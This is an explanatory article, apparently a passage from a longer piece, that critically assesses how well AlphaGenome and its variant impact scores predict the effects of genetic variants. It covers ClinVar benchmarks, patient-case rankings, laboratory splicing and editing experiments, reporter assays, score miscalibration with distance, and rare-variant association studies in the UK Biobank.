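However, a long input has very little chance to help on this task, which consists mostly of harmless variants in introns and harmful ones at splice sites. A model can recognise a broken splice site from the DNA right around it. A variant in an enhancer 200,000 letters from its gene would test the million-letter window more fairly, but ClinVar has few of those. Robson and Ioannidis also label the AlphaGenome entry "K562", after a line of leukaemia cells. If they used only the predictions for that line, the full set of tracks might have done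 better.

They could run AlphaGenome only on this task, because Google DeepMind had not yet fully released the model and the terms of its online service didn't allow evaluations of more than a million variants. Their results therefore don't show how AlphaGenome compares with Sei or other models on conservation or on the activity of regulatory DNA.

### What the labels rest on

In the table's "type of variant alone" row, a rule that uses only each variant's broad category, such as whether it hits a splice site, scores 76.74 on ClinVar. Variants at splice sites are easy to recognise and often harmful, so laboratories find and report many of them. A model can do well on ClinVar by learning this pattern and still be poor at separating two variants of the same type. The Atlas table avoids part of this problem by scoring each type separately, although an "intronic" group can still mix variants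 next to a splice site with others far from one.

Another problem is that laboratories often classify variants using the same kinds of evidence as the scores under test. *Variant interpretation using population databases* (2021), a guide to gnomAD, calls such databases essential for finding pathogenic variants among the many benign ones. Under the guidelines that most laboratories follow, a frequency above 5% is normally enough to class a variant as benign. The review *Increasing pathogenic germline variant diagnosis rates in precision medicine* explains that laboratories also consult computer predictions that draw on conservation, including CADD. It recommends combining these predictions with other evidence because they produce many false positives.

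AVI uses conservation as an input and learned from gnomAD frequencies. If a laboratory calls a variant benign because 6% of people carry it, AVI's developers would have called it neutral for the same reason, so a low AVI score rests partly on the same evidence as the laboratory's classification. Keeping ClinVar variants out of the training data doesn't remove this overlap. Switzerland Omics makes the same objection and adds that ClinVar is not fully independent experimental evidence.

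The overlap matters less when comparing AVI with its competitors. GPN-Star and CADD also rely on conservation, and CADD may have an advantage because some laboratories looked at its score before deciding on a label. AlphaGenome's own predictions can't have influenced labels that laboratories assigned before its release in June 2025. So the circularity probably inflates every tool's AUPRC, but it doesn't obviously explain AVI's lead in introns.

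AVI may become harder to test fairly. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, reports that the European Bioinformatics Institute is working to add AVI to Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor, a widely used annotation tool. Once laboratories see AVI scores when classifying variants, some new ClinVar labels will partly reflect those scores. A fair test would then need older labels or labels based on experiments.

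Robson and Ioannidis also question training models on the rarity of variants. In another of their tasks, models separate variants that appear only once in gnomAD from common or simulated ones. Robson and Ioannidis were surprised that models optimised for this task had little or no ability to pick out pathogenic variants in ClinVar. They believe CADD transfers better because its developers stop the training early, before the model fits its labels closely. AVI learned from similar labels but still does well on ClinVar, perhaps because it is too small to fit those labels closely.

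### Comparing variants with matched controls

Avsec and colleagues used a different design for non-coding variants that probably affect a trait or disease. They took 338 variants linked to Mendelian traits, which a change in a single gene can cause, and 1,140 linked to complex traits, which depend on many genes and on the environment. They matched each variant with nine controls, for totals of 3,042 and 10,260 controls. Matching on features such as distance from a gene prevents a model from scoring well based only on where harmful variants tend to be.

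The researchers then counted how many variants in each group had an extreme quantile score on at least one track for gene expression, chromatin accessibility, histone modifications or transcription factor binding. A stricter threshold increased the contrast between the likely causal variants and the controls, but it also excluded more of the likely causal variants.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of the 338 Mendelian variants and 2% of their controls pass the threshold. That is a tenfold enrichment, but 61 controls would pass along with 68 likely causal variants, and the other 270 likely causal variants would be missed. Among a patient's 10,000 candidates, the same threshold would produce about 200 false positives.

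The threshold has to be strict because a variant needs to pass it on only one track. On any given track, 1% of common variants have, by definition, a more extreme effect than the other 99%. AlphaGenome has 4,418 human tracks of the types in this comparison, so a common variant would be in that top 1% on an average of about 44 of them. The tracks overlap a good deal, so some variants pass on hundreds and many on none. Even so, a single extreme score is weak evidence, because a researcher who searches all the tracks will often find one.

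AlphaGenome probably missed more of the complex-trait variants because their effects tend to be smaller. A Mendelian variant must be damaging enough to cause a disease more or less by itself, while a complex-trait variant may raise the risk by only a few per cent. Many complex-trait variants are also common, so the quantile score compares them with similar variants. Some of the 1,140 may also be misidentified, since researchers usually infer such variants by statistical fine-mapping.

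Avsec and colleagues also sorted the detected variants by whether they affected expression only, local regulation only (accessibility, histone modifications or binding), or both. A variant that changes both accessibility and the expression of a nearby gene suggests a mechanism that researchers can test in the laboratory. The control comparison doesn't show whether that mechanism is right.

### Finding the cause in a patient's list

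The test closest to a geneticist's work used patients from the GREGoR Consortium, a group of researchers who study unexplained rare genetic disorders. It was retrospective, meaning that the researchers already knew the causal variants. According to Kahn, AVI ranked the causal variant among the patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD.

Out of 200 such cases, AVI would rank the causal variant in the first 50 for 59 patients, compared with 25 for the other score. Both do far better than chance, since picking 50 variants at random from a list of 10,000 would include the causal one only 0.5% of the time. This result is easier to apply than any of the AUPRC figures because it comes from the candidate lists of real people. Even when the causal variant is in the first 50, though, there may be up to 49 others to rule out.

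In the other 70.5% of cases, the causal variant could have ranked anywhere below the top 50, so a researcher can't dismiss a variant because its AVI rank is poor. Žiga Avsec told Kahn that AlphaGenome works well for some classes of variant, such as those that affect splicing or promoters, but can miss others, particularly in enhancers. According to Agentpedia, Martin Kircher of the Max Delbrück Centre, one of CADD's developers, told *Nature* that AVI won't replace experiments or the assessment of individual cases.

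AVI also uses no information about the patient, only 18 inputs describing the variant. It therefore gives a damaging change in a kidney gene the same score whether the patient has kidney disease or epilepsy. A geneticist would normally use the symptoms, the parents' DNA and knowledge of the gene to shorten the list. AVI's practical value depends on how much it adds to this information, which a ranking by AVI alone may understate or overstate.

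*Critical assessment of variant prioritization methods* describes a better test, a community challenge in which the organisers gave teams variants and symptoms from 175 people in 65 families. The organisers revealed the causal variants for 35 solved families, which the teams could use for training. They gave no labels for the other 30 families, and knew the answers for only 14 of those. Teams therefore couldn't adjust their methods to the test answers, and they had to work on unsolved cases alongside solved ones.

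The GREGoR test included only solved cases, which are likely to be easier because researchers had already found the variant and gathered enough evidence to accept it. They often did so with the help of existing scores, which may favour CADD over AVI, so the test may understate AVI's lead. For unsolved cases, 29.5% is probably too high. Their causal variants may act through distant enhancers or in tissues that nobody has sampled, and some are large rearrangements of DNA, which the Atlas doesn't contain.

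## Laboratory experiments that check the predictions

The GREGoR researchers also tried the AVI score on unsolved cases. In one case, Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and their colleagues at the Broad Institute used it to find a variant whose effect could be checked in the laboratory.

### A false splice site in *DNM1*

*DNM1* encodes dynamin 1, a protein that helps cells pinch off small pieces of membrane. Faults in the gene can cause epileptic encephalopathy, a group of severe epilepsies that also impair brain function. According to Google DeepMind, the Broad team used AVI to rank variants that earlier research had overlooked, and found one in *DNM1*. The AlphaGenome predictions behind the AVI score suggested that the variant creates a false splice site. The cell would then leave extra letters in the RNA and build a protein that is too long.

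The variant is almost certainly a G-to-A change at position 128,225,994 of chromosome 9. Switzerland Omics gives this change as an example from the Atlas preprint, and *9-128225994-G-A*, a page on the online variant lookup tool GeneBe, places it in an intron of *DNM1*.

The variant's position also fits the predicted effect. Introns normally end with the letters AG, and the next exon starts right after them. In one version of the *DNM1* RNA, the variant lies 41 letters before an exon, and the splicing model Pangolin predicts a new splice site two letters further on. This would be expected if the new A formed an AG with a G after it. The exon would then start 39 letters early, adding 13 amino acids to the protein without changing the rest of its sequence.

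The variant is easy to overlook because it lies 1,605 letters into an intron in the standard version of the RNA. GeneBe lists its AVI score as 25, which places it in the top 0.3% of all SNVs, a group of about 28 million. Its CADD score is 14, which is roughly the top 4%. The letter is poorly conserved, which may explain why CADD ranks it lower.

GeneBe automatically classifies the variant as "likely benign". The variant's absence from gnomAD counted as evidence of harm, but a benign rating from BayesDel, another computational score, outweighed it. The classification did not factor in splicing, although the same page shows that Pangolin predicted a new splice site with a score of 0.77 out of 1. ClinVar lists it as a variant of uncertain significance. A geneticist who relied on the automated classification would probably have dropped the variant, even though the Pangolin score was a good reason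 to keep it.

Researchers also already knew that changes in this part of the intron could be harmful. LOVD's *Variant #0000908423*, an entry in a public database of variants, describes a change only five letters away that arose anew in a patient. Researchers published it in 2023, and the entry classes it as likely pathogenic. LOVD's *Variant #0000904730* describes a variant 33 letters away in the other direction, which has 11 entries in the database. Researchers had shown that this variant causes faulty splicing in a minigene, a short artificial gene, and reported that the altered protein interferes with the normal one. These nearby variants make it more plausible that the Broad team's variant causes disease. They also mean that AVI led the team to a site already linked to disease rather than to a new disease mechanism.

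To test the prediction, the researchers made changes across a 265-letter stretch of *DNM1* and measured how often cells used the alternative splice site. They tested 796 variants in five cell lines, covering practically all of the 795 SNVs possible in a stretch of that length. The screen confirmed the predicted effect and found nearby variants with similar effects. Switzerland Omics gives the AUPRC of each method on these measurements.

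| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome, combined splicing score | 0.943 |
| AVI, part of the score attributed to splicing | 0.943 |
| SpliceAI | 0.940 |
| Pangolin | 0.939 |

All four did very well, and the differences are too small to matter. The experiment strongly supports AlphaGenome's splicing predictions in this stretch of DNA but gives no reason to prefer them to those of older models. AVI's contribution was a high place on a single list that covers every kind of variant, so the team didn't have to suspect splicing first.

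Cheng and colleagues also compared AVI with ten saturation genome-editing screens, in which researchers make every possible change to a stretch of a living cell's own DNA. AVI had the highest rank correlation with the measured effects in eight of them. Researchers have mostly run such screens on protein-coding exons and their edges, so the comparison provides little evidence about AlphaGenome's predictions for distant control regions.

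### Reconstructing the *TAL1* mutations

Long before AlphaGenome existed, laboratory researchers had found how small insertions near the leukaemia gene *TAL1* activate it. Marc Mansour and colleagues reported in 2014 that the insertions create a MYB binding site and, with it, a new enhancer. Two other groups of mutations also activate the gene, one in an intron and one beyond its far end.

Avsec and colleagues gave AlphaGenome the DNA with and without these mutations. They looked mainly at its predictions for common myeloid progenitors, early blood cells that were the closest available match to the cells in which this leukaemia starts. For the insertion that replaces C with ACG, the model predicted more of two chemical marks that go with active enhancers at the mutation. It predicted less of two marks that go with silent genes near the start of *TAL1*, more of a mark that accompanies copying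 into RNA along the gene, and more *TAL1* RNA. The predicted new enhancer and increase in RNA agree with the laboratory findings.

A model might predict activation for any insertion at that spot, so the researchers also tested the model on insertions of the same length with shuffled letters. The cancer mutations raised predicted *TAL1* expression more than the shuffled insertions did. The difference was largest in the relevant tissues, the thymus and early blood cells. For the single-letter mutation in the intron, the only controls were the other possible changes at the same position, so that comparison was very small.

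The controls make this a good reconstruction, but the developers already knew the mechanism when they chose the example. It shows that AlphaGenome can recover a known mechanism at a moderate distance, but it is little evidence of how often the model would find an unknown one. A more demanding test would disrupt the nearby ETS-like motif in cells with the insertion and check whether *TAL1* becomes less active, as AlphaGenome predicts.

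### Two edits in a blood-group gene

*AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) started from predictions about variants that nobody had characterised. The gene *RHD* determines whether a person's blood is Rh-positive or Rh-negative, which matters in transfusions and pregnancy. Changes to the gene's coding sequence don't explain every case of Rh-negative blood. Among 2,493 Rh-negative donors in China, up to a quarter had non-coding alterations, most of which affected splicing.

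The researchers ran AlphaGenome on SNVs and deletions in and around *RHD*, using its RNA predictions for K562, a leukaemia cell line that expresses the gene. Among the variants with the largest predicted falls in expression, they looked for ones that were in population databases but that the blood-group literature had not described in detail. They chose two SNVs 12 letters apart, close to where copying of the gene into RNA starts. AlphaGenome predicted a large fall in expression for one, a change from G to A, and a smaller fall for the other, a change from C to T.

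They then made the changes in K562 cells with a base editor, an enzyme that converts one DNA letter to another without cutting both strands. They measured *RHD* RNA and used fluorescent antibodies to measure the protein on the cell surface. The G-to-A edit clearly lowered both. The C-to-T edit had a weaker effect, as predicted.

This is direct evidence from the gene in its natural place, but it covers only two variants, and guessing would put them in the right order half the time. AlphaGenome predicted lower expression for both, but disrupting almost any sequence so close to the start of a gene may well have that effect. For comparison, the study did not test any edited variants that AlphaGenome predicted would raise expression or leave it unchanged.

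The base editor also changed other letters near the stronger variant. Liu and colleagues point out that AlphaGenome predicted a fall in expression for each of these changes too, and argue that the extra edits are informative. But they weaken the experiment as a test of single-letter predictions, because they make it impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the intended change. The paper is also inconsistent about the weaker edit. Liu and colleagues describe a marked reduction in expression in the results section, but write in the discussion that edits at lower-scoring sites "failed to produce meaningful changes".

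### Reporter assays

Editing cells one variant at a time is slow, so most large tests use reporter assays. Avsec and colleagues included two kinds in their evaluation of AlphaGenome.

The first, MFASS, tests whether a variant disrupts the splicing of an exon, using minigenes that each contain an exon and some of the DNA around it. Pangolin had an AUPRC of 0.54, AlphaGenome 0.51, and SpliceAI and DeltaSplice, another splicing model, 0.49 each. This is the only variant test in the *Nature* paper in which another model outscored AlphaGenome. As with *DNM1*, a specialised splicing model did about as well as AlphaGenome.

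The other comes from CAGI5, the fifth round of a community challenge in predicting the effects of variants. Researchers had changed the letters of a set of promoters and enhancers one at a time and measured how each change affected the activity of a marker gene. Avsec and colleagues calculated the correlation between predicted and measured effects for each promoter and enhancer, then averaged the correlations.

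| AlphaGenome predictions used | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Accessibility in the matching cell type | 0.57 |
| Accessibility in all cell types, combined by regression | 0.63 |
| Accessibility, RNA and histone modifications in all cell types, combined by regression | 0.65 |

The first result is about the same as for ChromBPNet and a group of Borzoi models. The other two are better than the competing models' equivalent results, but they depend on a regression that learns from reporter measurements how much weight to give each prediction. A researcher with a new enhancer and no measurements would get accuracy closer to the first result. Even a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation in measured effects.

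### Thousands of variants in neurons

A much larger outside test gave weaker results. Salomon, Deng and colleagues tested variants from gnomAD in human neurons grown from stem cells (*Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, 2026). They chose candidate control regions within 50,000 letters of the starts of 525 genes, most of them linked to brain or heart disease. They used a virus to carry 270-letter pieces of these regions into the neurons, each piece with its own barcodes. They measured each piece's activity as the ratio of its barcode RNA to its barcode DNA.

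Of 38,968 usable comparisons between two alleles, 1,018 (2.6%) showed a significant difference. The researchers tested how well several models could identify these variants. The table gives results for all variants and for those in pieces of DNA whose activity differed significantly from that of scrambled DNA.

| Method | AUROC, all variants | AUPRC, all variants | AUROC, active pieces | AUPRC, active pieces |
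|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.50 | 0.072 |
| Enformer and AlphaGenome | 0.57–0.58 | about 0.034 | 0.61–0.62 | about 0.10 |
| ChromBPNet, trained on the same kind of neuron | 0.58 | 0.064 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| AlphaGenome's encoder, retrained on the assay | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Without retraining, AlphaGenome was only slightly better than guessing and no better than Enformer, its much older predecessor. This is probably partly because the researchers averaged the size of the predicted change over all 11 output types and all cell types, so an effect found only in neurons would barely change the average. AlphaGenome's developers advise against averaging over tracks for this reason.

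For the last row, Salomon and colleagues kept the part of AlphaGenome that reads the sequence, trained a new final stage on their own measurements, and tested it on data they had left out of the training. The increase from 0.58 to 0.78 suggests that AlphaGenome had already learned a good deal about these sequences that the standard scores didn't capture. Some of the gain must also come from learning patterns specific to this assay, which the other models weren't trained on.

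Even a perfect model of the genome might predict this assay's results poorly, because the assay tests each piece of DNA without its natural packing, neighbouring control regions or usual distance from the gene. A piece that neurons normally keep tightly packed can become active, and a variant that works only together with a distant enhancer may appear to have no effect.

Most of the pieces of DNA also had little activity to begin with. Only 2.1% were significantly more active than scrambled DNA and 4.8% were significantly less active, and a further drop is hard to detect when activity is already low. AlphaGenome's AUROC was higher, about 0.72, for variants in the most active quarter of the pieces. A positive result in a reporter assay is therefore reasonable evidence that a variant can affect regulation, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that it can't. Some of AlphaGenome's apparent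 false positives may be correct predictions about the natural gene.

The results in neurons also test the idea behind AVI's training, which used rarity as a stand-in for harm. Effects were significant for 2.1% of variants with a frequency above 5% and 3.0% of those seen only once in gnomAD. That small difference is partly due to Salomon and colleagues using Enformer to select rare variants that were likely to have an effect. Among randomly chosen variants seen only once, the figure was 2.3%. This suggests that rarity is a very noisy label for variants in promoters and enhancers, where AVI has less to learn from than at splice sites. It doesn't refute AVI's approach, because natural selection acts on health and fertility, which a marker gene doesn't measure.

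### Scores from different places

The CAGI5 correlations compare variants within one piece of DNA at a time. A geneticist with a patient's genome has to compare a variant in one gene's promoter with a variant in another gene's enhancer, which requires scores that mean the same thing in both places. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, a July 2026 preprint, tests whether AlphaGenome's raw expression scores meet this requirement.

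The study covers 20,549 SNVs in 15 promoters and enhancers. The measurements come from reporter assays published in 2019, the same experiments that CAGI5 drew on. For each promoter or enhancer, the study compares the spread (the typical distance from the middle value) of the predicted effects with that of the measured effects. If AlphaGenome's scale were right, the ratio of the two spreads would be about the same for all 15.

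The ratio instead varied 177-fold. The predicted spread was typically 2.3 times the measured spread for promoters within 500 letters of the start of a gene, and typically a tenth of it for enhancers at least 10,000 letters away. Seven of the 15 sites show the range.

| Gene | Distance from its start (letters) | Measured spread | Predicted spread | Ratio | Rank correlation within the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
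| *HBB* | 47 | 0.119 | 0.687 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 0.252 | 0.300 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.237 | 0.137 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *RET* | 9,710 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.237 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A raw score of 0.1 is unremarkable in the *HBB* promoter, where it is about a seventh of the typical spread, but in the *SORT1* enhancer it is more than 12 times the typical spread and would stand out from nearly all the variants around it. A genome-wide cut-off of 0.1 would accept many ordinary *HBB* variants and reject a *SORT1* variant with a score of 0.05, even if it were the strongest in the enhancer. A combined list ordered by raw score could therefore be poor even if AlphaGenome ranked the variants at each site perfectly.

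Quantile scores wouldn't solve this, because two variants with the same raw score on a track also get the same quantile score, wherever they lie.

When the study pooled all the variants and ranked them by the size of their raw scores, the AUC was about 0.56, meaning that a variant with a measurable effect outranked one without only about 56% of the time. The preprint attributes this to the inconsistent scale, but its results suggest that scale is only part of the problem. If it were the main problem, dividing each score by the spread at its own site should have helped more. Doing so raised the AUC only to 0.59, and with so few sites, that gain could easily be due to chance.

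The rankings within sites were often poor too. The preprint concludes that AlphaGenome "ranks variants well within a locus", yet the rank correlation was above 0.4 at only four of the 15 sites, and at most 0.26 at the seven sites more than 9,000 letters from a gene's start. The July study used only the RNA predictions. The CAGI5 results were better, probably in large part because Avsec and colleagues used predicted accessibility, which is closer to what a reporter assay measures.

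A more serious problem with the comparison is that the *SORT1* enhancer is 123,000 letters from its gene in the genome, but close to the marker gene in the assay. AlphaGenome predicted the effect on *SORT1* at the natural distance. An enhancer may well have less influence from far away, so even a perfect model could predict a narrower spread than the assay measured. The preprint acknowledges that reporter assays differ from the natural gene, but still treats the whole mismatch as AlphaGenome's error. Avsec and colleagues found that AlphaGenome underestimates the influence of very distant enhancers in experiments on natural DNA, so it plausibly underestimates this one too, but the 177-fold figure is not a good estimate of how much.

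The study has other limits:

- Only five of the 15 sites are at least 10,000 letters from a gene's start.
- It took the largest effect across about 400 tracks, which may not come from the cell type in the assay.
- It used a model version called FOLD_0, apparently one of those trained on part of the genome, and not the distilled student.
- It tested only raw scores, and its data date from 17 July 2026, almost two months before the Atlas came out.

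### First by measurement, fourteenth by prediction

According to the preprint, C228T in the *TERT* promoter is the most common non-coding driver mutation in human cancer. It creates a binding site for ETS-family proteins and raises *TERT* activity. In brain-tumour cells, it had the strongest measured effect of the 777 variants tested in the promoter. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that the mutation would increase activity but ranked it 14th.

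The variant's rank of 14th out of 777 puts it in the top 2%, so a researcher who tested the model's top 20 would include it. The preprint presents the rank as a demotion, but it would be a failure only for someone who needed the model to identify the single most important variant. The prediction also wasn't specific to brain-tumour cells, and the correlation across the promoter ranged from 0.31 in a kidney cell line to 0.52 in the brain-tumour line.

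Older papers give the same variant's position in a previous version of the reference genome, 115 letters away from its current position. When the author entered the old position, AlphaGenome's online service returned a score without any warning, although the reference letter in the request didn't match the genome there. Anyone who compares predictions with published experiments should check the reference letter first.

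### Whether the AVI ranking solves the problem

AVI scores are ranks among all SNVs. Ranking doesn't change the order of the raw scores, though it makes the results look as if they were on a common scale. If the raw AVI score placed an ordinary promoter variant above a damaging enhancer variant, the published score would too.

Any improvement has to come from the way AVI combines its inputs. Conservation doesn't depend on AlphaGenome, and accessibility scores seem to be less affected by distance than expression scores. In a second analysis in the July preprint, of 4,800 control variants around 12 genes, the spread of AlphaGenome's expression scores shrank about 25-fold between the promoter and 100,000 letters away, while the spread of its accessibility scores shrank only about twofold. AVI could therefore still give a distant enhancer variant a high score if the variant changed accessibility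 at a conserved position. However, AVI's training on rare and common variants doesn't ensure that it corrects properly for distance.

The GREGoR test is some evidence that AVI scores can be compared across the genome, because each patient's candidate variants came from many parts of it. But AVI could have done well on that test by detecting splicing and protein damage, while still scoring enhancer variants poorly. Its eight wins in ten genome-editing screens don't show whether scores are comparable across the genome, since each screen compares variants only with others in the same screen.

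A first check would take little work, because the AVI scores of all SNVs are available to download. A researcher could look up the 20,549 variants and repeat the pooled comparison, though this would still rely on reporter assays. Switzerland Omics proposes a more convincing experiment. Researchers would choose many variants of uncertain significance in advance, covering several predicted mechanisms, and introduce them into suitable cells or organoids (small tissues grown in the laboratory). They would then compare the predicted and measured changes in direction, size and cell type. If the experiment included variants in enhancers at many distances from their genes, the results would also show whether a score means the same thing in different parts of the genome.

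## Studies of large populations

Laboratory experiments can show that a variant changes a gene's activity in cultured cells. To find out whether it affects people, researchers compare the genomes of many thousands of people with their measured traits. They have used AlphaGenome and the Atlas to choose which rare variants to include in the statistical test and, afterwards, to suggest how a variant might act.

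### Why researchers test rare variants in groups

A genome-wide association study tests variants one at a time. For a trait such as height, researchers fit a straight line that relates the trait to the number of copies of the alternative allele each person carries (0, 1 or 2). They then divide the slope by its standard error, which measures how uncertain it is. The result, the test statistic, is roughly

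z = b √(2p(1 − p)N)

Here b is the effect of one copy of the variant in standard deviations of the trait, p is its frequency and N is the number of people. With so many tests, some large values turn up by chance, so researchers usually require a z of at least about 5.5, which chance alone would produce in about one test in 20 million.

In a study of 54,000 people, a variant with a frequency of 30% and an effect of 0.05 standard deviations has a z-score of about 7.5. A variant with a frequency of 0.01% and an effect 20 times as large has a z-score of 3.3, because only about 11 people carry it. Most rare variants have even fewer carriers.

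Researchers get around this by pooling the carriers. In a burden test, they count how many rare variants from a chosen group each person has, then treat the count as if it were a single variant. Some protein-coding variants are easy to group, since those that cut the same protein short probably have similar effects. It is much less obvious which non-coding variants belong together. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) grouped them by known regulatory regions, among other categories, and by overlapping windows of 2,000 letters along the genome.

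In one of their results, for height, grouping rare variants gave much stronger evidence of an association than testing them one at a time. Variants in the untranslated stretch before the protein-coding sequence of *FGF18* had a combined p-value (the probability of a result this strong by chance) of about 3 in a trillion. The best single variant had a p-value of about 6 in 100 million, well short of the study's strict threshold. Variants in the coding part of the gene showed no association.

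The estimated effects of individual variants in that group ranged from 6.7 centimetres taller to 2.9 centimetres shorter. Opposite effects partly cancel in a burden test, so the team also ran two other tests: SKAT, which allows for opposite effects, and ACAT, which also allows for variants with no effect.

### What a filter gains and loses

Harmless variants are usually the bigger problem. Suppose a group has m equally frequent variants, a share f of them have the same effect b, and the rest do nothing. The average effect is then only fb, and for rare variants the burden test gives

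z = f b √(2mpN)

A perfect filter would keep only the fm variants that matter, all with the full effect b, so that

z = b √(2fmpN)

The second value is 1/√f times the first. If 10% of the variants matter, a perfect filter multiplies the test statistic by about 3.2.

Suppose that in a group of 50 variants, each with a frequency of 0.01%, only five raise the level of a protein, each by one standard deviation. With 54,000 participants, testing the whole group would give a z-score of 2.3, while testing only those five would give 7.3. Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants and regulatory regions*, ran 123 million group tests on non-coding DNA. The simplest correction for that many tests would require a z-score of about 6.2, so only the test of the five variants would detect the effect.

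In practice, a filter drops some variants that matter and keeps some that don't. If it keeps a share s of the variants that matter and a share k of all variants in the group, it multiplies the test statistic by s/√k. In the example, a filter that keeps four of the five variants that matter and four of the 45 harmless ones has s = 0.8 and k = 0.16. It doubles the statistic to about 4.6, which is still too low for the researchers to detect the group.

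Filtering can also weaken the test. A filter that keeps 1% of the variants in a group must keep more than 10% of the variants that matter to improve on the unfiltered test. Choosing 1% at random would cut the test statistic to a tenth of its unfiltered value.

The losses are probably spread unevenly over the genome. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration* found that AlphaGenome's raw scores tend to be unusually small for enhancers far from their genes. A filter that applies a single cut-off to these scores across the whole genome could work well next to a gene but remove nearly every useful variant from a distant enhancer. Finding no association in that enhancer would then be only weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

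### Proteins in the blood

Gareth Hawkes, a research fellow at the University of Exeter, tested the Atlas on whole-genome data from more than 54,000 participants in the UK Biobank. He looked for rare non-coding variants that affect protein levels in the blood and grouped them by their predicted molecular effects. According to Google DeepMind, this produced 22% more non-coding associations.

Kahn reports that the baseline was the same analysis without the Atlas, but it's less clear what that analysis already contained. In their study of height and body mass index, Hawkes and colleagues had already narrowed some groups using conservation and CADD. If the baseline for proteins did the same, the 22% is a gain over those older filters, which would be more impressive than a gain over no filter. It also matters whether the Atlas groups replaced the old ones or were tested in addition to them, because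 extra tests make chance findings more likely.

Better statistical methods can also find more associations using existing annotations. *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations* describes a method that weighs several annotations together and found 10.2% more associations with blood traits in the UK Biobank. This result can't be compared directly with the Atlas's because the traits and tests differ. A fairer comparison would run both on the same proteins.

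In one region, the Atlas cut the number of candidate variants from 526 to four. If those four were exactly the ones that mattered, and all 526 were equally frequent, the test statistic would rise about 11-fold. That is the best case, and a short list can also leave out a variant that matters.

Google DeepMind highlights variants that it describes as "driving" the levels of two proteins: PLA2G7, which researchers have linked to ageing, and EGLN1, which helps cells sense oxygen. Causes are easier to identify among rare variants than common ones, because rare variants tend to be inherited with fewer others that could be mistaken for the cause. But neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor Kahn's report mentions an experiment that edited these variants, so "associated with" would be safer than "driving".

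Blood proteins are also a favourable test for the Atlas. A variant that changes a gene's RNA can change the amount of that gene's protein in few steps, which leaves less room for other influences to hide the effect. Neither AlphaGenome nor the AVI model was trained on the participants' protein levels, so those levels didn't affect which variants were chosen.

Neither account mentions a replication in a second group of people. This is a serious gap, given how the team's earlier results, obtained without the Atlas, fared in replication. In that earlier study, of height and body mass index, Hawkes and colleagues looked for their UK Biobank associations again in 225,515 participants of the American All of Us study.

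| Associations from grouped rare variants | Tested again | p-value below 0.05 | Passed the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding | 118 | 91 | 45 |
| Non-coding | 50 | 6 | 3 |

Chance alone would give two or three of the 50 non-coding groups a p-value below 0.05, so six is not many. Some of the others may still be real. All of Us was half the size of the original sample and more diverse, and a rare variant from Britain may have hardly any carriers in that sample. Still, a non-coding association found only in the UK Biobank may not replicate elsewhere, whether or not the Atlas was used to find it.

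### Body mass index

Hawkes also used the Atlas to look for non-coding variants linked to body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by height squared. The UK Biobank data contained hundreds of millions of non-coding variants. He kept the 1% with the highest predicted impact and found 19 genetic regions linked to BMI. In *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas*, the University of Exeter says the ranking shows how likely a variant is to cause disease, but AVI scores only rank variants by predicted impact.

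The 19 regions have no published baseline comparable to the one for proteins. Without the Atlas, Hawkes and colleagues had already found 25 independent non-coding groups associated with BMI in up to 447,461 UK Biobank participants. Regions and groups are different units, and the analyses may have used different thresholds, so the two counts don't show whether the Atlas did better or worse. It would be more useful to know how many of the 19 regions the earlier analysis missed, and how many of those appear again in All of Us.

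BMI is harder to study with AlphaGenome than the level of a blood protein, because a variant has to affect BMI through appetite, metabolism or something else that AlphaGenome doesn't model. Google DeepMind claims only that the regions could help direct further research.

The regions may be most useful for identifying genes. In the earlier study, 97% of the rarer single variants associated with height that also showed up in All of Us participants of European ancestry lay within 100,000 letters of a known common variant for height. About 44% of the genome lies that close to such a variant, which makes the overlap less striking. But researchers have a better reason to study a gene when both a rare variant and a common one point to it.

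### From an association to a gene and a direction

Most association studies still deal with common variants. Their tests produce a group of neighbouring candidates, and the difficulty is finding out which gene the causal variant affects and whether it raises or lowers that gene's activity. The direction matters for drug development because blocking a protein makes sense if too much of it raises the risk of a disease, but could do harm if too little does.

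The standard approach, colocalization, compares the disease association with eQTL data from the same region. A program called COLOC estimates the probability that one variant causes both the disease association and the difference in gene expression, rather than two separate nearby variants. If they share a cause, researchers can infer whether higher or lower expression raises risk. For example, when the allele that raises risk also lowers expression of a gene, low activity of the gene probably raises risk.

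AlphaGenome doesn't need eQTL data for the region, because it predicts the effect of each candidate variant on the genes around it. Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome with COLOC on the 18,537 groups of candidate variants described earlier. They counted a group as solved by COLOC if the probability of a shared cause was above 95%. The two methods mostly solved different groups.

AlphaGenome had its clearest advantage with rarer variants. Among the 20% of groups with the lowest variant frequencies, the stricter version of its method solved about four times as many as COLOC. This makes sense because an eQTL study needs data from people who carry a variant to measure its effect. The version of GTEx that the colorectal cancer researchers below used has whole-blood data from 670 donors, so it would contain only about 13 copies of a variant with a frequency of 1%. AlphaGenome predicts a variant's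 effect from the DNA sequence, whether the variant is common or rare.

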